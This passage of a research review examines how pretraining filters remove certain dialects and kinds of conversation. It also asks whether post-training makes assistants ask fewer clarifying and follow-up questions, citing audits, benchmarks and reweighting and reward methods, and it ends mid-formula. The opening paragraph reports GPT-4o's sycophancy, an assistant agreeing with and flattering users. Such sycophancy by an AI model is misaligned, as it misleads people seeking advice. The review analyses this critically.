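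Ratings are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate the cause without rewarding every reply that avoids a thumbs-down. Written corrections are more informative because users often describe the fault in them. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when a user learns later that advice was bad, but a user could also stay satisfied for months with an assistant that always agrees. The risk is greatest in personal matters. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

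## Whose speech and which kinds of talk do filters remove?

Filters remove some people's speech, and some kinds of talk, much more than others. In the best-known case, a word list deleted pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. Quality filters also change the mix of talk, and can halve the share of comment sections or raise it by half. Harm filters may change the mix too, but the main audits haven't tested this.

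### People named in the text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and then tested seven filters. The reports describe eight methods of keeping out harmful text, from word lists to an unexplained "safety policy". Reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention any method. Outsiders therefore often can't check what a developer removed, and have to run published filters on public text instead.

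The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each from Common Crawl. A program found people's names and matched them to Wikipedia pages, and a database supplied each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people on average. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

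| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality: similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
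| Quality: similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women even less visible in training data. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with C4's word list. The gap for Perspective is only about 20 mentions in all five samples. The Reddit-based quality filter has a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%.

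Part of the gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it isn't among the top five in the unfiltered text. A developer may want to remove many of those sentences. Other matches look like mistakes. The hate-speech list's most frequent matches include "married to" and "of white", and those for C4's list include "dick", which is also a man's name.

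The quality filters could not replace harm filters, because they kept a larger share of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged than of all sentences. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

Counting names measures who is mentioned, not who is speaking. A sentence that insults a famous woman counts the same as one that quotes her. The method also misses anyone without a Wikipedia page, so Ana and Ben's thread would not be counted, and it leaves out references such as "she" or "the Nigerian students". The researchers applied the harm filters to single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted the whole page, so the real losses from that word list could be much larger than the table shows.

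### African American English

Much of the concern about whose speech filters remove comes from an earlier audit of C4. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. They sorted the pages with a program that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data which words are associated with which groups. The word list had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

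Many of the deleted pages weren't obscene. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of them by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample that the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

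The word list also tended to remove long pages. It deleted about 8% of C4's pages but 21% of its tokens, so the deleted pages were on average about three times as long as the pages it kept. Long forum threads are therefore especially likely to be removed, whatever their subject.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question using 12 pretraining collections and 16 newer filters. Its counts for C4 imply that the word list removed about 37% of the African American English, close to the earlier figure. But pages in African American English made up only 0.11% of the collection before the list was applied and 0.07% after.

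The sorting program that both studies used often picks out texts with no features of African American English. Three native speakers of the dialect read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had selected and found such features in at most 45% of the texts in any group. Among texts that the program rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, the share was 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore partly measures the removal of junk pages about hip-hop rather than the removal of people's speech.

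The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Deas and colleagues also used a program that searches for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All 17 were less frequent after filtering with the word list. The list also helped by removing many texts that the native speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to write.

For the newer filters, the researchers compared equal numbers of web texts that a sorting program had classed as African American English and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including those for toxicity, gave the texts classed as African American English lower average scores, which makes them more likely to be deleted. This suggests that the gap persists in filters that go beyond simple word lists. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the sorting program was often wrong. The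 researchers used only texts it had classed with at least 80% certainty, but in C4, fewer than a third of the texts it classed as African American English at that threshold contained the dialect. The rest may include texts such as lists of search terms, which a good quality filter should score low.

A second test avoided this problem by using tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations, all from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than either the tweets or the lyrics. But the test had no matching conversations between white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two groups' conversations equally. Transcripts like these are also scarce online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of training data more than filtering does.

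Toxicity classifiers can learn bias from the people who label their training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. It also describes a 2021 test in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

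More recent systems still show gaps, though their size varies a lot. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators, using five dialects of English. One filter's block rate for harmless requests was 28 percentage points higher in Chicano English than in standard American English. Indian English showed almost no gap. Adding a similar amount of ordinary typing errors didn't have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unusual spelling. These filters don't select training text, but a developer who used a similar one to do so could expect similar errors.

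Dodge and colleagues warned that models trained on filtered text would handle minority groups' writing badly, but didn't test this by training any. For an assistant, the main danger is misunderstanding what people write. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote White Mainstream English, so an assistant has to understand these users but doesn't need to sound like them.

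### Comment sections, transcripts and reviews

Quality filters change the mix of formats as well as the mix of speakers. Wettig and colleagues measured this on 200 billion tokens of web text, from which each of two filters selected about 30 billion. The table gives each category's share of the text. The last two rows are subjects, which the researchers classified separately from formats.

| Category | Before filtering | Filter for educational value | Filter for text like GPT-4 chats |
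|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Subject: family, friends and relationships | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Subject: entertainment, including humour | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

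The educational filter reduces the share of most kinds of personal talk, but the other filter increases the share of several, so quality filters do not always reduce the share of conversation. Both filters still discarded most of the text in comment sections. The educational filter kept about 8% of it, and the other filter kept about 22%, even though it favoured comment sections.

A developer with plenty of web text may not miss what filters remove, but when the amount of training is fixed, every encyclopedia article included takes the place of other text.

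Optimising for benchmarks encourages these choices. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the resulting mix, tutorials rose from 3.6% to 20.3% of the text, and transcripts of speech fell from 2.5% to 0.1%. Neither test measures whether a model can follow a meandering interview, so a developer who optimised for them would see no reason to keep interview transcripts.

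Filtering doesn't always change a collection's balance of subjects. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a collection whose balance hardly changed during filtering and deduplication. The balance shifted only at the end, when the makers deliberately gave more weight to health, science and education. But Wettig and colleagues found that subject and format are nearly independent, so a collection could keep all its text about health while losing the forums where patients talk to each other.

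Some cleaning rules remove talk for reasons unrelated to harm or quality scores. C4's rules deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in punctuation. An acknowledgement such as "I see." or an indirect objection such as "Oh really?" would disappear if it stood on its own line. The longer posts around it could remain, so a model would train on people's main points without the short replies between them.

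None of these audits measures how a harm filter changes the share of forum threads, arguments, jokes or talk about distress. The available categories are too broad to show this, because jokes are grouped with films and celebrities, and mental health with medicine. The health category more than doubled its share under the educational filter, from 6.5% to 14.3%, but this could mean more medical articles and fewer people describing their own distress. The audits also don't count clarifying questions or conversational repairs before and after filtering.

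A first measurement of what the word list removes would be fairly easy. Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without the word list applied, and Wettig and colleagues released their tools for sorting pages by format. Using those tools on both versions would show whether the word list removed more comment sections than encyclopedia articles. Identifying arguments and expressions of distress would require new labels.

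### A man who filtered his own messages

Web filters remove strangers' words, but Tobias Weinberg chose what to remove from his own. Weinberg, a researcher with a speech impairment, types what he wants to say on his phone and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he trained a model on his own conversations to suggest the rest of a sentence.

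He first logged everything he typed in face-to-face conversations for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. Within two weeks he noticed he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman because he knew the app was storing what he typed. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. Some of his ordinary speech therefore never reached the dataset, and there is no way to measure how much.

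He then took out messages he didn't want to disclose, and a standard toxicity filter removed another 269, or 1.4% of the total. One of those 269 was a protest that what he had written was "not just" bullshit. Like Ben's reply, it contains a swear word but serves a useful purpose in the conversation, here defending his work.

He filtered the messages partly for privacy, since he had to upload them to OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. He also didn't trust a model to judge when a curse or a dark joke would be welcome, so he kept those for himself and trained it only on what he was happy to have it say for him.

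Over the next three months, the model picked up much of his manner. It switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does and helped him explain his research, but it was much less useful in bars, where the subject changed quickly. Weinberg and colleagues call the result a "well-behaved" version of him. They argue that the self-censorship and filtering most affected humour and ways of taking a stance, where a personal model could have been most useful.

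That is a reasonable reading of his diary, but they didn't train a second model on the unfiltered messages. The model was also given only the sentence he was typing and none of the conversation before it, which alone could explain its trouble in bars. The filtering didn't solve the privacy problem either, since the model sometimes brought up his religious background with colleagues when it was irrelevant.

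The loss affected Weinberg less than it might affect someone who relied more on the suggestions. He accepted a suggestion in only 153 of 6,564 messages, and he could always type the swear word himself.

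## Do assistants collaborate less like people, and is filtering the cause?

Assistants ask fewer questions than people do in similar conversations. Preference optimisation probably explains part of this gap, but a base model can show some of it before any post-training. Harm filtering may contribute too, although none of the studies that measured the gap tested filtering separately.

### Fewer questions, at different moments

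Shaikh and colleagues measured the gap in 2023 by having language models replace the person leading a conversation. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, online English lessons, and chats in which one person asked another for a charity donation. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave a model the real conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and generated messages.

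GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act (about 73% if the nine comparisons in the paper's main table are weighted equally). The gap varied a lot between settings. In emotional support, 27.9% of people's messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 10.8% of the model's. In the English lessons, the two rates were almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.6%. GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in the support or charity chats, but people asked few there too (3.1% and 0.3%).

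A model could also ask plenty of questions at the wrong moments, so the researchers measured whether it used grounding acts in the same places as people. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which two speakers make the same choice, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two supporters each ask a follow-up question in 28% of their turns. If they choose at random, they will match in about 60% of turns ($0.28^2 + 0.72^2$). If they actually match in 74%, kappa is $(0.74 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.35$. When Shaikh and colleagues gave pairs of counsellors the same support chats, kappa for follow-up questions was 0.36, so even counsellors often disagree about when to ask. Kappa between GPT-3.5 and the original supporters was lower, at 0.12.

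Logs of real use show a similar shortage of follow-up questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled chats from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat and compared them with chats in which a person played the assistant. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants. Some of this difference comes from their roles, since users are the ones who want something, but users asked only 1.7 times as many as the people playing the assistant.

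The evidence on clarifying questions is weaker. *Navigating Rifts* reports that AI assistants were three times less likely than people to clarify, based on 2% of the assistants' turns and 6% of their users' turns. But people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The AI assistants differed more clearly from people in that role by giving more than the user had asked for, in 45% of turns compared with 5%. Users also corrected misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with an AI, compared with 3% with a person. The AI and human conversations involved different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

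*Navigating Rifts* also used 1,740 opening requests from WildChat to test whether models can tell when to clarify, follow up or simply answer. Seven models averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. The scoring is debatable because the researchers judged what each request needed from what the user wrote after an older model's reply. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request to clarify, though a general answer could also be useful.

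In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people each solve a series of puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw a target pattern and described it, and the other had to choose the right four pieces from 24 similar ones and put them in place. The same four pieces came up in every puzzle, so partners who were building common ground should have improved, but the pairs' accuracy didn't change significantly.

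The chat logs suggest why. In one, a person asked "is that right?", and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece, then had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Earlier studies of human pairs found that people ask and check more when they can't see each other's work, but in this study clarifications and repairs became rarer. Poelitz and colleagues had no human pairs of their own, so differences in the task or the software could explain part of the contrast with those earlier studies.

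### Newer models

Newer models still tend to ask too few clarifying questions, though they differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studied AI agents on long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models ambiguous programming tasks, and nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the tasks required. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that models handle explicitly missing information much better than a user's unstated intent.

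Models seem able to form questions, even though they ask few clarifying ones. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) had models conduct interviews to find out what a piece of software should do. GPT-5.2 asked 414 probing questions, which seek new information, but only 23 clarifying ones. Claude Opus 4.5 asked 109 probing questions and 7 clarifying ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) likewise argues that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

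These studies mostly measure models against what a task requires, not against people, so they are weak evidence about whether a person would have asked more questions. They also don't include the leading models of autumn 2026.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though other differences between the models may explain this. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the concern that answering an assistant's question may make users feel understood, so that they check its next answer less carefully even when it contains errors.

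### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people outside conversation, using a much larger dataset. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Participants made risky choices, played economic games, or judged whether strings such as "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers then measured how much probability base models and their post-trained versions gave to each person's actual response.

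Base models predicted people better than instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

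These effects are small. If the scores followed bell curves, a $d$ of 0.16 would mean that a random score from the base model was higher than one from the post-trained model about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The evidence for growth over time also comes from a single model family.

Post-trained models tend to give more predictable answers, which could make them poor at matching the variety in people's answers. But they were also worse at picking the most likely human response, so Binz and colleagues conclude that predictability can't be the only reason. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people show in reasoning tasks.

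None of this measures conversation, so a model that predicts fewer human errors in a word-recognition task could still produce good clarifying questions.

Games with several rounds are a little closer to conversation, because each move depends on what happened before. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. Base models predicted people's choices better by nearly 10 to 1, but post-trained models did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves models towards predicting what a player ought to do, which matches what people do until reciprocity and retaliation begin to matter. Repairing a misunderstanding also depends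 on earlier turns, but the study tested how well models predicted people's choices and didn't examine how the models themselves talked.

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) points in the opposite direction. It compared base and post-trained models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. Post-training made the models worse overall at predicting the next word, with perplexity rising from 9.9 to 13.9 for Llama 2 7B. But the paper also searched for groups of similar words in similar contexts where one model had a clear advantage, and the chat version of Llama led in 17 of the 26 groups. In both model families tested, the post-trained versions were better at predicting conversational phrases and common constructions, such as "have a word with" somebody.

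This fits with the shortage of questions, because knowing stock conversational phrases mostly helps a model sound human. Tjuatja and Neubig couldn't test whether the models would use such phrases to clear something up, because almost none of the text was live dialogue.

### What a base model already lacks

Filtering before pretraining should affect the base model, so if the base model already asks too few questions, that is a reason to suspect the pretraining data. Shaikh and colleagues used the emotional support chats to test versions of Llama 7B from several stages of training. The preference-trained versions learned from real human feedback, through either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives the share of messages containing each act.

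| Speaker | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Base model | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

About three quarters of the gap in follow-up questions existed before any post-training. The base model's rate was 12.3 percentage points below people's, and the rate after DPO was 16.7 points below. The base model used acknowledgements and clarifying questions at least as often as people did, but often at different moments.

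Filtering could have caused the base model's lack of follow-up questions, but so could other things. The supporters had taken a tutorial on emotional support before the chats, so they may have asked more questions than most people do online. The base model was also a small one from 2023 and may have been poor at following the conversation. *Navigating Rifts* suggests that pretraining text may contain many how-to articles, which would lead a model to give instructions before anyone trains it to.

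Pretraining filters can't easily explain the widening gap that Binz and colleagues found. A base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining text, so the difference between them must come mainly from later training. The Qwen base models also got better at predicting people from one generation to the next. They might have improved more with less filtering, but nobody has trained the models needed to find out.

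### Demonstrations and preferences

Example conversations rarely show the assistant asking questions, so they could teach it to answer at once. Shaikh and colleagues looked at UltraChat, a synthetic fine-tuning collection, and found that the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of samples. They then trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and tested ten snapshots of it during training. More training did not change the model's agreement with people about when to use grounding acts.

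This suggests that continuing supervised fine-tuning does little further damage, but the example conversations could still be part of the cause. The researchers didn't report how Mistral performed before fine-tuning, so the model could have changed before the first snapshot. They also didn't compare single-turn examples with longer conversations. In the Llama results, clarifying questions did become less common after fine-tuning, but they are so rare that the drop is roughly eight messages out of 1,100.

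Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model that had already been fine-tuned on human responses from some of the experiments. This fine-tuning made it better at predicting people's responses, even on new tasks ($d = 0.28$). The choice of training examples therefore matters more than whether a model is fine-tuned.

The evidence against preference optimisation is stronger. Shaikh and colleagues continued training the Mistral model with DPO, which uses this loss for each pair of replies:

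$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for questions, but if rejected replies contain more of them, making questions less likely will usually lower the loss.

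In UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference dataset that the researchers used, preferred replies contained questions less often than rejected ones (13.8% versus 18.4%). As DPO training went on, the model agreed less with people about when to use follow-up questions, acknowledgements and clarifying questions. The correlation between training steps and kappa, which measures this agreement, was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

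However, the model didn't use fewer grounding acts overall. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of its messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, well above the human rate, and clarifying questions rose slightly, from 0.5% to 0.9%. These changes in frequency are less certain than the decline in agreement, because the ten snapshots came from a single training run and the margins of error before and after DPO overlap for all three acts.

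The Llama results, which are based on human preferences, partly confirm the finding. Compared with fine-tuning alone, follow-up questions fell by about a quarter after DPO and a fifth after PPO. Clarifying questions fell slightly after DPO but rose slightly after PPO.

A likely reason, according to *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), is that raters usually judge one reply at a time. A rater comparing a finished draft with the question "Do you mean the whole project, or just the launch?" may find the draft more helpful, even if it rests on a wrong guess. To address this, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) had annotators judge each question by the answer it eventually led to.

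### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning for correctness could discourage questions in a similar way. In a typical maths task, the problem contains everything the model needs, a checker rewards the final answer, and there is no user to reply. A model can therefore train on many such tasks without ever earning a reward for asking a question.

The evidence that reasoning training makes assistants collaborate less like people is mostly indirect. In Binz and colleagues' study, models trained to reason behaved slightly less like people than instruction-tuned models did, but the experiments weren't conversations. On the *Navigating Rifts* test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 25.3%, the same as GPT-4o. This doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless, because GPT-4o asked questions so rarely that there was little room to do worse.

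Letting a model think for longer has mixed effects. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took slightly fewer turns to clarify the task with thinking on than off, although thinking can improve the final code. In *ReqElicitGym*, step-by-step reasoning increased the number of clarifying questions from 23 to 31 for GPT-5.2, from 7 to 15 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 16 to 22 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both tests changed how a trained model worked through a task, not how its developer had trained it. A fair test of the cause would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

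### What harm filtering could still explain

None of these studies compared the number of grounding acts in two models that differed only in whether they had safety filtering. Their results on preference optimisation can't show whether filtering is the cause either, because preference data often mixes helpfulness with safety. The human feedback behind the Llama models, for example, included Anthropic's comparisons for training a "helpful and harmless" assistant. If raters rejected some replies for being unsafe and others for asking a question instead of answering, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the loss of follow-up questions.

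The older experiments with BlenderBot and DialoGPT came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. BlenderBot learned from the safe replies added to its training data to change the subject, while DialoGPT disagreed as often after training on filtered replies as it had before. Neither experiment counted clarifying questions.

A direct test would compare pairs of base models that differ only in their harm filter, using Shaikh and colleagues' conversations after giving both models in each pair the same post-training. It would need far more conversations than the original study. With about 1,100 supporter messages, of which roughly 3% contain a clarifying question, the margin of error is more than a percentage point, so a filter could remove a third of a model's clarifying questions without producing a clear result.

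The test would also need heated conversations, which these studies mostly left out. The support chats, lessons and charity appeals all came from settings where people had reason to be polite, and *Navigating Rifts* used the version of WildChat without toxic chats. If a harm filter mainly removes examples of people asking and objecting while they swear or argue, its effect should be largest in heated conversations.

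## How can conversational habits be kept without bringing back harm?

Developers can reweight filtered data so that habits such as asking questions and objecting become as common as they were before filtering, or they can reward those habits during post-training. Reweighting corrects only the filter's effect, so it can't make up for habits that were already too rare in the unfiltered text, or undo what preference optimisation does later. Rewards act on the finished assistant's behaviour, but a badly chosen reward can teach it to sound human without cooperating, and even good clarifying questions and sincere-sounding warmth have drawbacks.

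### Reweighting what a filter left

An early example of reweighting comes from image generation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI set the filters to miss as few of these images as possible. They removed roughly 5% of the pictures, most of which broke no rule. A model trained on the remaining pictures produced almost only images of men for the prompt "a ceo", a stronger bias than in a model trained on all the pictures. A possible cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%.

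OpenAI corrected this with example weights. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections to estimate $P(x)$, the probability that an image $x$ came from the unfiltered one. The weight of each image was then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{1 - P(x)}$$

An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that had become rarer. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" differed from the originals by about 1%. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on prompts that had shown the bias.

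The same arithmetic applies to conversations. Suppose that dialogues with a clarifying question make up 10% of a collection before filtering and 6% after. In an equal mixture of the two versions, the probability that such a dialogue comes from the unfiltered one is $0.10/(0.10+0.06) = 0.625$, so its weight is $0.625/0.375 \approx 1.67$. The share of other dialogues rose from 90% to 94%, so each gets a weight of $90/94 \approx 0.96$. Applying these weights to the filtered collection returns the share of dialogues with a clarifying question to 10%.

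A developer doesn't have to list the habits that the filter removed, but the classifier has to be able to detect them. A classifier that mostly distinguishes subjects would detect that talk about relationships had become rarer, but not that people had stopped asking each other what they meant.

Weighting can't restore a kind of dialogue that the filter removed completely, because no examples remain to weight. If a filter deletes every dialogue in which friends swear, the weight of 1.67 applies only to polite dialogues. Clarifying dialogues make up 10% of the collection again, but none of them is like Ana and Ben's.

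Reweighting can also increase the proportion of harmful text in the filtered collection. Harmful text that a filter misses often resembles the text it removes, so the classifier is likely to give it a high weight. Suppose 2% of the remaining clarifying dialogues are harmful, because many come from heated threads, compared with 0.5% of the others. Harmful dialogues then make up 0.59% of the collection before reweighting and 0.65% after. The increase is small here, but a missed harmful conversation to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 would count four times.

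Large weights may also create a privacy problem. OpenAI found that every training image its earlier models reproduced exactly had many near-duplicates in the data. Giving an example a large weight works like duplicating it, so a weight of 20 on a few surviving private conversations could lead a model to repeat them, while a weight of 1.67 is much less risky.

A more precise filter needs less correction afterwards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company later made its filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against images of women. An equivalent filter for conversation would keep Ben's reply in the first place.

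### Rewarding human-likeness

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built a score for how human a speaker seems and trained models to raise it. They started with Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and a language model and guesses which is the person. After dropping games with very short conversations, they had 557 left. Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-5 reads both conversations from a game, guesses which partner is human, and gives its reasons.
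2. A clustering program and a language model condense the 2,735 reasons into 32 traits.
3. GPT-5 rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait.
4. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, learns how strongly each trait indicates a human. The researchers keep the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative.
5. Eight models, playing medical patients, generate 12,600 conversations, and GPT-5 rates these on the 16 traits.
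6. Direct preference optimisation trains other models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each of 7,175 pairs.

If $A_i$ is the rating on trait $i$ and $W_i$ is its weight, the score is

$$\text{Human-likeness} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{16} W_i A_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. The score identified the speaker correctly in 77% of the Turing-test conversations. It also worked on a separate set of conversations about cancer care, where a randomly chosen human patient scored higher than a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 patient about 91% of the time.

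Training on the score made a model seem more human to people as well. In 326 comparisons, 69 participants played doctors, chatted with two simulated patients side by side, and chose the more human one. A trained version of Qwen2.5 14B had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the original Qwen and 34.3% for GPT-4o mini.

The weights show what kind of human-likeness the training rewards. The table gives nine of the 16.

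| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Building on the other person's message | 0.31 |
| Impatience and quick endings | 0.26 |
| Admitting ignorance and asking to learn | 0.12 |
| Staying on topic and steering the conversation | −0.18 |
| Natural follow-up questions that advance the chat | −0.43 |
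| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Brevity has by far the largest weight, and follow-up questions lower the score. Clarifying ambiguous questions was one of the original 32 traits but was not among the final 16, so it doesn't affect the score.

Suppose a model replies to Ana's news with "ah that sucks". Adding "how did your team take it?" might raise the reply's ratings for follow-up questions from 1 to 5 and for building on her message from 2 to 4. If nothing else changes, the score changes by $4 \times (-0.43) + 2 \times 0.31 = -1.1$. Training would then favour the shorter reply, which sounds human but is less cooperative.

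Each weight describes a trait's effect when the other 15 ratings stay the same, and several of the traits overlap, so the negative weight for follow-up questions doesn't mean that people rarely ask them. A Turing test is also an odd conversation, because the judge is there to question the other two participants. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the negative weights are hard to interpret and that the traits may not suit other settings.

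After training, Qwen's ratings changed most on brevity. The human evaluation can't show whether the model became less cooperative, because the model played a patient, and patients mostly answer questions. An advantage of the method is that a developer can see the problem in the list of weights and fix it by hand. Giving follow-up questions a positive weight would make the score a less faithful summary of the Turing tests but probably a better reward for an assistant.

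### Rewarding what a reply leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Their assistant writes several candidate replies. For each one, GPT-4o mini plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation. The reward for a reply $m$ is the average result over these continuations $t$:

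$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,S(t) - \min(\lambda\, n(t),\, 1) + J(t)\,\big]$$

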